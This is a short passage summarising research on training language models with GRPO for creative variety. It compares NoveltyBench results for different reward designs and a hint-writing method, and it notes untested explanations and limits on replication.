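*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train one model on Darling's reward and another on quality times embedding distance. Out of 64 answers to a NoveltyBench prompt, one of these models gave 16.4 that were novel, good and distinct, and the other gave 7.6. The paper's alternative, which trains a second model to write a short creative hint for an unchanged answering model, reached 22.8. The researchers argue that rewarding a particular creative answer makes it more common and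 therefore less creative. The group baseline could also explain the lower scores, but they did not test this. Their method partly avoids the baseline's effect because one term in its reward measures variety among the answers that a single hint produces, which doesn't depend on the other hints in the group.

The Team-GRPO paper came out in November, and no other team appears to have reproduced its training results yet. All its language-model runs used the same 9-billion-parameter model and lasted at most 500 steps. Nobody has yet changed only the baseline in Darling while keeping its reward, classifier and groups of eight.
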